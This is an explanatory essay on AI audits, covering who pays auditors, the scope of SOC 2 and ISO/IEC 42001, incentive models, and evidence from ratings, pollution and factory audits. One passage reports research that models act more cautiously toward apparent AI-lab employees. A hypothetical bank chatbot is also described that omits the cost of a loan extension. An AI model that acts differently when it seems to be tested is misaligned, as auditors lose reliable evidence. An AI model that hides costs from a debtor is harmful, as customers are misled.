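# AI safety audits: who pays for them and whom they protect

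## Who orders, pays for and relies on an AI audit

In an AI audit, someone outside the team responsible for an AI system examines the system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and writes a report. Much of the vocabulary comes from accounting, where companies have long paid outside accountants to vouch for their books. As with financial audits, companies now buy audits, tests and certificates for AI systems because a corporate customer asks for one, a law requires one, or an insurer wants one before it sets a premium. The general term for all of these is assurance, meaning work that is supposed to give someone justified confidence in a system.

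The company being audited (the auditee) usually chooses the auditor, agrees with the auditor on what to examine, and pays for the audit. The people who talk to the AI system, or whom it assesses, are not parties to that contract. Whether they still benefit from the audit depends on what the auditor tested, who saw the results and who could act on them.

### Audits, evaluations, certificates and internal tests

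People in the field use "audit" loosely, with two rather different meanings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models, by auditors with deep access to staff, confidential records and the models' internals. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, Danaé Metaxa, co-author of the book *Auditing AI*, describes nearly the reverse, in which researchers probe a system without seeing its internals and measure its outputs. The difference matters financially because a researcher who probes from outside needs no contract with the company and owes it nothing. However, that researcher cannot read the company's instructions to the model or its logs of real conversations. An auditor with inside access needs the company's consent, and the company attaches terms to it.

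An evaluation is narrower than an audit and tests what a model does or can do, such as how often it gives a wrong answer to a fixed set of questions. It may form part of an audit or stand alone. In certification, an outside body states that a product or management system meets a named standard. Most readers see the certificate but never the evidence behind it. Internal testing is testing by the company's own staff. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" is a better word than "audit" when a product team checks its own work, and that the worth of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit doing it.

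### A bank, a chatbot and a customer in debt

Suppose a bank buys a support chatbot for its website from a vendor, which built the chatbot on an AI laboratory's language model. The laboratory is the developer, the vendor is an intermediary, and the bank is the deployer. A customer who is two months behind on a car loan opens the chat and asks for help.

This is a realistic case. According to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026), lenders have begun to use AI to arrange late payments under the lender's rules and to help borrowers choose a hardship programme. The article also notes that extending a car loan can add interest and leave extra payments at the end of the term. So a chatbot could offer the customer an extension and leave out the added cost without telling her anything false. Errors can hurt her too. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau,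 the US regulator for consumer finance, published *Chatbots in consumer finance* in 2023, it warned that wrong answers from a bank's chatbot could lead people to the wrong product or to fees and penalties.

The customer needs to know whether the chatbot will deal with her honestly. She needs to know whether it will tell her what each option costs, whether it will mention the hardship programme if she qualifies or press her to pay today with the rent money, and whether it will respond sensibly if she writes that she cannot cope. These are matters of conduct, which here means how a model treats the person it is dealing with: its honesty, any flattery or pressure, and its response to distress.

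### The steps of an engagement

An engagement begins when **someone wants assurance**. Here, before the bank signs with the vendor, its purchasing department wants to know that the vendor will keep customers' data safe.

**Someone then appoints and pays an auditor.** The vendor hires an accounting firm to carry out a SOC 2 examination. (SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports under standards from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body.) The bank could have ordered the examination instead. According to guidance from ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, the auditor's client is normally the company receiving the service when work is outsourced. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) proposes that every audit state who selected the auditor, who funds it, and whether it ever helped to build or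 run the system. Formal rules already cover this kind of independence, which concerns who controls the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites professional codes and ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems.

**The auditor and client next agree on the criteria and the scope**, meaning the systems, risks and time periods the audit covers. According to KPMG, a SOC 2 examination concerns controls for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The auditor judges these controls in light of the company's own service commitments and system requirements. If the vendor never promised that its chatbot would mention the cost of an extension, the auditor has no missing control to report, even under "processing integrity", which might seem to cover the debtor's question.

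The auditor gathers evidence by reading policies, sampling records and interviewing staff. The interviews may matter most. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors chiefly need access to people. Krywko also reports an August 2026 finding by Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, that models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but answers to apparent AI-lab employees tended to be more cautious. How a chatbot responds to a tester is therefore imperfect evidence of how it responds to a debtor, a difficulty that auditors of ledgers do not face. *Who Audits Whom* sensibly proposes that each important record should state which population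 it came from and what the auditor excluded, and that a record without that statement can support no conclusion beyond what the auditor observed.

**The auditor issues a report**, which often has few readers. According to Sensiba, an audit firm, a SOC 2 report is only for the parties it specifies. The US Department of Labor (2022) lists the readers as the company's management, business customers, business partners and other specified parties. A company can also buy a SOC 3 report, a summary that leaves out the detailed list of controls, and give it to anyone.

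**The bank relies on the report.** It reads the report and signs the contract, which makes it the relying party. ICAEW's *Three-party relationship* names the parties to an assurance engagement as the responsible party (the vendor), the practitioner (the accounting firm) and the users. The users are the people for whom the practitioner writes, so the user of the SOC 2 report is the bank. The person typing into the chatbot, its user in the everyday sense, is not one of these parties. Under the international framework that ICAEW's *The five elements* summarises, an engagement needs at least one intended user other than the responsible party, and the bank alone meets that requirement.

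**Finally, someone may have a remedy if the report is wrong.** The AICPA undertakes in *System and Organization Controls* to act against members who fail to follow professional standards, and it helps regulators, including by referring cases to state accountancy boards. This disciplines the auditor but doesn't compensate the bank, which would have to look to its contracts, let alone the customer.

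### What the paperwork covers

By the time the chatbot goes live, four kinds of document are likely to exist.

| Document | Who pays | Who may read it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security attestation (SOC 2) | The vendor | The vendor, the bank and other specified parties | Whether the vendor's controls over its systems and data worked |
| Management-system certificate (ISO/IEC 42001) | The company that holds it, here the vendor | Anyone may see the certificate; the company usually keeps the audit report | Whether the company has a working system for managing its AI |
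| Model safety report, or "system card" | The laboratory, though philanthropy supports some outside testers | Usually the public | What the model can do, and how it behaved in tests |
| Internal test results | The bank and the vendor | Their own staff, and perhaps a bank supervisor | Whether the chatbot met the targets they set for it |

All four could be accurate and favourable even if the chatbot steers the customer into the more expensive option. The SOC 2 auditor looked at controls, and the certification body looked at management procedures. The safety report is more relevant because it may include tests of honesty or flattery, but the laboratory tested its model without this bank's instructions, which may well determine whether the chatbot mentions the hardship programme. Internal tests are the most likely to answer the customer's question, because the bank can test the finished chatbot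 with as many fictional debtors as it likes. However, no assurance rule requires the bank to run these tests, and the customer could not read the results if it did.

The gap between testing a model and testing the product built on it is widespread. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a 2025 count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI were aimed at the model and 3% at the full system. The paper's own search, in late 2024, narrowed 4,259 documents on AI auditing to 58 that treated how systems are joined together as central. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed an auditing method rather than applying an existing one, and about 5%, or three documents, concerned finance.

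The most ambitious current proposal would not close the gap on its own either. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors consider harm to users from unintended behaviour, as well as emotional dependence and self-harm, so their audits would partly cover conduct. But they would audit only developers, not companies that merely deploy someone else's model. They reason, fairly, that an improvement by the developer reaches every product built on the model, and that an audit of the bank would be fully credible only if someone had audited the model too. They accept that deployments need their own assessments.

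### False findings, misdirected scope and withheld results

People who distrust audits that the auditee paid for may have any of three concerns, and the bank example shows how much these concerns differ.

They may mean that the auditor lies or softens the findings to keep a client. For example, the accounting firm might see that former employees of the vendor can still open customer files, but falsely report that access controls worked. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" where auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine. Experiments outside AI provide evidence that payment by the auditee biases reports.

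They may instead mean misdirected scope, where the auditor honestly answers a question the customer did not ask. The access controls worked and the report is true, but the chatbot still hides the cost of the extension. This can happen without bad faith from anyone. The bank had good reason to ask about data security, and a leak of her loan file would hurt the customer too. The harm comes when readers mistake the narrow finding for a broad one. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells such assessments, warns of this mistake in *Schellman CEO*. Brundage and colleagues use the accountants' term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor agreed to do.

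Or they may mean that the customer never learns what the audit found. Suppose the bank does hire outside testers to pose as debtors, and the testers find that the chatbot often fails to mention the hardship programme. They report this truthfully to the bank, which files the report without telling customers. This is a withheld result, even though the audit's scope and finding were right.

These three problems need different remedies, and an honest auditor removes only the first. An incorruptible auditor appointed and paid by the state would still tell the debtor nothing useful if the job was a SOC 2 examination, and publishing the full SOC 2 report would not help her either. Even a test of exactly the right conduct is worth little if the tester fears losing the contract. Payment affects all three problems because the party that pays commonly has a say in the choice of auditor, the scope and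 who reads the report.

### Why the audited company usually pays

There are decent reasons for the company to pay for the audit. It holds the evidence, so an auditor needs a confidentiality agreement with it to get access to system instructions, conversation logs and staff, and it is convenient to settle the fee in the same agreement. The company also has the budget. A single borrower with one question cannot afford to commission a study of a chatbot, and if she did, every other borrower would benefit for free, so each has reason to wait for someone else to pay.

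It also seems fair that the company, not taxpayers, should pay for checking the chatbot, since the company released it and profits from it. Brundage and colleagues mention that the company benefits too, by finding faults before they become expensive incidents and by gaining an advantage in selling to cautious buyers.

All of this supports making the company bear the cost, but it gives much less support to letting the company pick the auditor and set the questions. Payment can be separated from control, for instance by having companies pay a levy into a fund that a regulator runs. Brundage and colleagues list that option among others but recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

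### Three regimes

Enterprise compliance products and outside audit markets both bear on the customer's case. Enterprise compliance products are attestations and certificates, such as SOC 2, that companies buy to satisfy other companies. Desai reports that the AICPA now offers SOC 2 together with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. Outside audit markets consist of specialist firms and non-profits that examine AI developers, mostly by invitation. Illinois has now made an audit compulsory, but Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

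Consumer protection law places duties on the bank towards its customer, whether or not anyone has conducted an audit. Colorado's new AI rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 a business in California must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back.

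## How being paid and chosen by the audited company changes an auditor's report

The accounting firm that examines the chatbot vendor's controls might discover that former employees can still open customer files. If the vendor would much rather the report left this out, the firm has to decide whether to include it.

### The auditor's choice

A simple model of that decision needs four quantities. Let *d* be the extra chance of losing the client if the firm tells the truth. (It is the extra chance because the vendor might leave anyway, over price for instance.) *V* is the value of the fees the client would pay in future, *p* is the chance that someone later catches the firm hiding the fault, and *L* is what the firm then loses in fines, damages and business from other clients. On average, honesty costs the firm *d* × *V* and concealment costs it *p* × *L*. A firm that cares only about money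 hides the fault when

*d* × *V* > *p* × *L*

Suppose that reporting a fault raises an audit firm's chance of losing the vendor by 40 percentage points (*d* = 0.4), and that the vendor's future fees are worth $200,000. If the firm hides the fault, it has a 2% chance of being caught (*p* = 0.02), which would cost it $1 million. The expected cost is then $80,000 for reporting the fault and $20,000 for hiding it, so the firm is $60,000 better off hiding it. With the other numbers unchanged, reporting would be more profitable only if the chance of detection exceeded 8% or the loss from detection exceeded $4 million.

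If a regulator assigns the firm to the vendor and the vendor cannot dismiss it, *d* falls to zero, so the left side is zero however large *V* is. The $20,000 expected loss from concealment then makes honesty the better choice. The vendor could still pay for the audit through a levy, and the firm would gain nothing by pleasing it. But if a charity paid the fee while the vendor still picked the auditor each year, the firm would have as much reason to please the vendor as before.

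The inequality leaves out the cost of testing. Suppose proper tests would cost the audit firm $30,000, and it could skip them and write a clean report anyway. Even with *d* at zero, the $30,000 saved exceeds the $20,000 expected loss, so the firm skimps. A secure appointment removes the firm's motive to please the client but not its motive to skimp, so somebody still has to check its work. The vendor could also offer a bribe, which would give the firm a reason to conceal problems again.

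Many real auditors would report the fault even at a loss to themselves, but some bias may be unconscious. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in 1997 that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If they are right, the threat of punishment deters less than the model suggests, because an auditor who sincerely believes the client's explanation doesn't think there is anything to hide.

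### Shopping among honest auditors

A company can also get a flattering report from honest auditors by hiring several and publishing only a favorable result. Suppose a chatbot is bad, but audits are imprecise and an honest auditor would pass it with probability *q*. If the company hires *n* auditors whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* = 0.3, that chance is about 66% for three auditors and 83% for five.

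This makes a pass less informative for the reader. Suppose half of all chatbots are good, and an honest auditor passes a good one 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If every company gets one audit, 75% of the chatbots that pass are good. If every company may try up to three times, nearly all the good ones pass, but so do about two-thirds of the bad ones, and only 60% of those that pass are good. (The damage is smaller if auditors use the same methods, since they will then tend to make the same mistakes.)

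Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond is to default, worked under conditions that made it easy for issuers to shop for ratings. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites the US securities regulator's finding that an agency typically received its fee only if the issuer had the rating published. It also quotes a former president of Moody's, one of the three big agencies, who acknowledged that "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

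Companies can shop for a favorable report even when every auditor is honest. Assigning auditors at random would stop this, and so would requiring companies to disclose every audit they commission.

### What certifiers choose to reveal

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Roughly, this is because a seller would pay little for a certificate marking its product as barely adequate, whereas a simple pass gives weak and strong sellers the same reputation, and the certifier can charge all of them for it.

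*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) similarly concludes that when sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers inform the public, gives everyday examples. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory on large appliances, gives the exact energy use and the expected cost. The vendor's management-system certificate resembles Energy Star because anyone may see the certificate, but the vendor usually keeps the report private.

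A pass/fail certificate that the seller buys can still be informative. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers decide whether to seek certification, buyers also learn from a missing certificate, because it suggests that the seller has something to hide. When buyers order the certification, they learn nothing from its absence. This supports letting sellers pay, but only if buyers know that the certificate exists and notice when it is missing. A bank's purchasing department may well notice, but a customer who is behind on her car loan almost certainly won't.

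A sponsor, meaning the owner of a product or idea, faces a trade-off when choosing a certifier. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models this choice among certifiers that differ in how sympathetic they are to the sponsor. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval persuades more users, so the sponsor doesn't always choose the most lenient one. In the model, a sponsor with a more attractive product can persuade users with a friendlier certifier's approval, and it makes fewer concessions to them. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) found patterns consistent with this among the bodies that set technical standards.

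This suggests that an admired AI laboratory could choose a lenient auditor because people want its model anyway. The choice would not then be evidence of a bad model, but users would lose the changes that a tougher auditor would have demanded. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on the private choice for mildly attractive offerings, and that partial regulation makes matters worse for attractive ones.

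### Credit ratings and the effect of competition

Bolton and colleagues model the conflict of interest and the shopping together. A rating agency sees an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good, and publishes a rating only if the issuer agrees to buy it. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by giving a good one. If the investment later defaults and investors discover that the agency had seen a bad signal, they ignore its future ratings. The agency therefore inflates its rating when the fee exceeds the loss it expects from a damaged reputation. This is the same inequality as the auditor's, with *d* equal to one and the fee in place of *V*.

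They divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's motives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. Inflating ratings is more profitable when more investors are trusting, and during a boom, when few investments fail and lies are rarely exposed. It is also more profitable when the issuer is a large or repeat customer, which means a larger *V* in the terms above.

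In Bolton's model, two competing rating agencies often serve the market worse than one, because an issuer who dislikes the first rating can buy the second. Lizzeri found, by contrast, that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. The results differ because only Lizzeri assumes that certifiers commit in advance to a rule about what they will disclose. An AI auditor whose contract lets the client decide what to publish is closer to Bolton's agencies, so adding more audit firms to the market would not solve the problem.

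In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying a credit rating agency a fixed fee in advance removes its reason to inflate ratings. But the issuer can still shop around for the best rating, so the regulator must also require disclosure of every rating an issuer requests. Bolton and colleagues add that an agency that has already been paid may put less effort into getting the rating right.

Data on actual ratings support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

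### The Gujarat experiment

One weakness of the evidence on ratings is that nobody knows what the right rating was. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured the truth directly. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors of industrial plants were selected and paid, then measured both the auditors' accuracy and the plants' pollution.

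Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules included decent safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a plant in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

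The researchers studied all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random | Lowers *d* |
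| Fee | The plant negotiated and paid it | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees | Lowers *d* and covers the cost of looking |
| Back-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced | Raises *p* |
| Accuracy pay, second year only | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the back-checks | Raises *L* |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported particulates, a harmful component of smoke, above the legal limit at 7% of plants, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An honest auditor with a faulty instrument would be unlikely to produce that pattern.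 Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed the plant within the limit.

That rate fell by about 80% under the new system. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), so Duflo and colleagues could check whether the new system had simply attracted better auditors by comparing each firm with itself. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. This is the best evidence in this literature for the inequality above, because it shows the same firms reporting differently under different incentives.

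The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the overall difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine.

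The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters. Accurate reports changed those plants' behaviour because the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

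The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the effect, because every plant in the new system got all four and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the changes would work alone. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep writing the same reports. Without random assignment, an auditor caught by a back-check might still profit from being known as lenient. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors unable to afford the measurements.

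The evidence on the accuracy pay, which began only in the second year, is weaker. Just as it started, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the pay had an effect, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could have caused the jump. The experiment therefore strongly supports the full package but gives little support for adopting only the central pool or only the random assignment, as several reforms proposed for AI would.

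### Factory audits for global brands

Clothing and electronics brands commonly require their suppliers to follow a code on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and use outside auditors to check that they do. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the factory does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

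When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid (5.9 on average instead of 6.5). The study compared audits of the same factory at different times, so the gap isn't just because worse factories had different payers. The evidence is still weaker than Gujarat's because the payer wasn't assigned at random, although the brands usually decided who would pay, and interviewees told the researchers that a factory's record didn't drive the decision. There were also no back-checks, so the study counts only the violations auditors reported, which may differ from the actual number.

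The 8% difference is also far smaller than the one in Gujarat, plausibly because the brand nearly always decided which factories needed an audit, regardless of who paid. The auditing company had to please the brand to get more work, and the brand wanted to avoid a publicized fire at its supplier. Payment by the auditee probably does less damage when the report's reader keeps control of the rest of the engagement.

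Some of the other differences had nothing to do with fees. Auditors reported 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. The reason could be friendship or a tendency to look again in the same places, and changing who pays would fix neither. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two, a larger difference than the one associated with who paid.

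Short and colleagues also cite earlier studies, some of them Toffel's own, that found auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or had lucrative opportunities to sell other services to the companies they audited. In the model, those other services make *V* larger. Lives can depend on these audits. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to a respected standard for working conditions, and weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits.

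### The TRUSTe privacy seal

The nearest precedent for an AI certificate aimed at the public may be the TRUSTe seal, which commercial websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. TRUSTe began as a non-profit, but, as eWEEK pointed out, its income came from the companies it certified.

*Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman's 2006 research summary, compared certified and uncertified sites among more than 500,000 popular websites. SiteAdvisor, a website safety rating service, classed 5.4% of sites with the TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

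Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* attributes this pattern to lax checking, which gave dubious sites a reason to apply. A company with a bad reputation has more to gain from a badge than a company with a good reputation, so a badge that is easy to get attracts the wrong applicants. The pattern doesn't mean that the seal made websites worse.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous, since 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and every certified website had to make changes first. Both sides' figures could be right, because a certifier that rejects 12% of applicants can still certify a worse-than-average group if the applicants were bad enough to begin with. TRUSTe's standards also covered only consumer privacy, while SiteAdvisor rated safety more broadly. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the seal's narrow scope, which visitors could miss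 if they read it as a general assurance, rather than false findings by TRUSTe.

In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with TRUSTe over false claims about TRUSTe's own work. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its advertised annual re-examination more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, and had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (Bailey, 2014) quotes the agency as saying that "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers". The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

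TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed re-examination. A serious review of a company's privacy practices probably costs more than that, so TRUSTe likely saved money by skipping them, and it paid the penalty years after the first missed review. The order raised the potential cost of doing it again, since each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $16,000. But TRUSTe's clients had little reason to complain about missed reviews, and visitors to the websites had no way of knowing about them.

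### When reputation keeps an auditor honest

Defenders of client-paid auditing reasonably reply that an auditor's signature is worth money only because readers trust it, so an auditor who sells false reports destroys the value of its own signature.

The model allows for this, because *L* includes business from other clients. If exposure would cost the accounting firm $5 million in lost work instead of $1 million, then even with a 2% chance of detection, concealment would cost it $100,000 on average. That is more than the $80,000 at risk from honesty, so the firm would report the fault. Large firms with many clients can easily have that much to lose. Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's biggest accounting firms, collapsed after the failure of its client Enron.

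However, the people who write a firm's reports do not always share its interests. A partner whose bonus depends on keeping one client may worry more about that client than about the firm's reputation. Griffin and Tang found a similar pattern at a credit rating agency, where the team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the team closer to selling them.

A bigger difficulty is that an auditor has a reputation with both its clients and its readers, who may want opposite things. Bouvard and Levy (2018) model a certifier that must attract both. Its certificates persuade nobody if it seems too lax, but weak sellers stay away if it seems too accurate. Its profit is highest between these extremes, so a certifier that has become known for accuracy may have reason to become less accurate. Competition between certifiers reduces this problem if each seller can go to only one, but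 worsens it if sellers can collect several certificates, as AI companies can.

In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 firms that plants in Gujarat had chosen and paid to audit them. Fifteen firms understated pollution on average, though the understatement was statistically clear for only seven. The firms ranged from having no detectable bias to being off by 1.5 standard deviations.

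So why would any plant hire an accurate auditor? It seems that a relatively clean plant could use one to show the regulator that it had little to hide. The head of the regulator told the researchers that the agency knew the good auditors from the bad. Plants that hired a firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy suffered 22% fewer costly penalties than plants with a firm at the 25th, and the better firms appeared to earn more. (With only 17 firms, the figures on pay are too imprecise to lean on.)

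This supports the reputation argument, but it also shows how much that argument depends on the reader. The accurate firms survived because a reader could recognise them and had the power to reward their clients. Without that reader, a plant has no reason to pay extra for accuracy. Even with one, most audits stayed poor, because dirty plants preferred lenient auditors and could find them.

An auditor need fear for its reputation only if someone relying on its report would notice a fault and object to it. That fear should make the auditor fairly careful about the data security of the bank's chatbot, because if customer files leak, the bank will find out and ask who vouched for the vendor. It should do much less to make the auditor report that the chatbot fails to mention the hardship programme. The debtor who took the more expensive extension won't complain, because she doesn't know she had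 another option, and she never sees the audit report. The bank might notice the omission if it looked, but it has little reason to object because it collects the extra interest.

### From factories and bonds to AI

None of these studies examined an AI audit, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries or countries. The figures of 29% for false pollution readings and 8% for additional faults found when the payer changed should not be applied to AI audits. Gujarat's auditors were mostly small firms selling audits below cost to plants widely known to pollute. A large accounting firm with a global brand has more to lose, and its clients' problems are often less flagrant.

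The incentive should carry over to AI audits, since it depends on who can dismiss the auditor and not on what the auditor examines. In one respect it may be stronger, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A specialist evaluator that offends one of them risks losing a large part of its possible market, while an auditor of textile plants has many other potential clients.

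The Gujarat reform may not work for AI audits. It relied on back-checks, which required an agreed way to measure pollution and a legal limit to compare it with. A second tester could repeat an auditor's conversations with a chatbot more cheaply than an engineering college can sample a chimney, provided the vendor had kept the same model and the bank had kept the same instructions. But two competent testers might disagree about whether a reply pressed the customer to pay or merely reminded her that she could. Without an agreed way to judge this, a regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a pool, but still be unable to tell the accurate ones from the lenient ones.

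## What companies buy when they buy AI compliance

The compliance products that companies buy today mostly cover things auditors can easily agree on, such as whether a former employee can still log in, rather than conduct, which is harder to judge. A vendor that wants to sell a chatbot to a bank will probably come across SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, and software that gathers evidence for auditors or filters a model's replies. A bank customer who is behind on her car loan benefits from these products to the extent that the harms she fears are the ones the bank fears too.

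### SOC 2 reports

For a SOC 2 examination, the vendor writes a description of its system and gives the auditor evidence of its controls, such as a list of who can open customer files. Licensed accountants then apply the AICPA's criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Security is the only required subject, and the vendor chooses any others.

A Type I report covers how the vendor designed its controls as of one date. A Type II report covers whether those controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. Buyers usually prefer Type II, and most vendors renew it every year. Both types describe the past, so if the vendor replaced its chatbot's language model the day after the period ended, the report would still be accurate, and the bank might keep relying on it for most of a year.

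The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A separate proposal would change how a company describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The consultation is public, so a consumer group could ask for a criterion on how automated systems treat the people who use them. Such a criterion could affect many companies at once, because their buyers already demand SOC 2 reports.

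### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews a company uses to govern its AI. An auditor checks that the company follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year in between.

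In a comparison of AI frameworks, the security specialist Zeltser notes that the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 are themselves accredited. In the United States, ANAB accredits them, and Schellman, Desai's firm, was the first it approved for this standard.

Certifying a process is different from testing a model's output. Suppose the minutes of the vendor's monthly risk committee record that the chatbot often fails to mention the bank's hardship programme. The committee judges the risk acceptable, assigns someone to monitor it and schedules a review. A certification auditor could reasonably conclude from these records that the management system works. A tester posing as a debtor would report that the chatbot doesn't mention the programme.

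To its credit, ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess how their AI systems may affect individuals and society as well as the business. A company must therefore consider the people its system affects, though it still decides how much weight to give their interests. A good process can also catch faults that a test misses. A test covers only the questions the tester thought to ask about the version running at the time, while a company that studies its complaints may notice a fault nobody anticipated.

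Reviewing a company's policies can be very different from testing its AI system, even when both are meant to check the same narrow requirement. A draft AI certification from HITRUST, a body that certifies information security, requires that an AI system keep sensitive data, such as personal phone numbers, out of its replies to users. A tester would start by trying to get the chatbot to reveal a phone number. Under the draft's suggested assessment, the assessor is first to "Validate the existence of a written or undocumented policy" and then look for evidence of procedures.

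### AIUC-1

AIUC-1's requirements cover both process and testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote it for AI agents, which can answer questions and also take actions, such as issuing a refund. The full July 2026 release accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board on AI in finance. The Board coordinates financial regulators internationally.

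The release contains 51 requirements in force. Most require policies, safeguards or records, but six require outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover resistance to attack, harmful outputs, off-topic outputs, other high-risk outputs that the company has defined, hallucinations (false statements a model makes up), and the agent's use of its tools.

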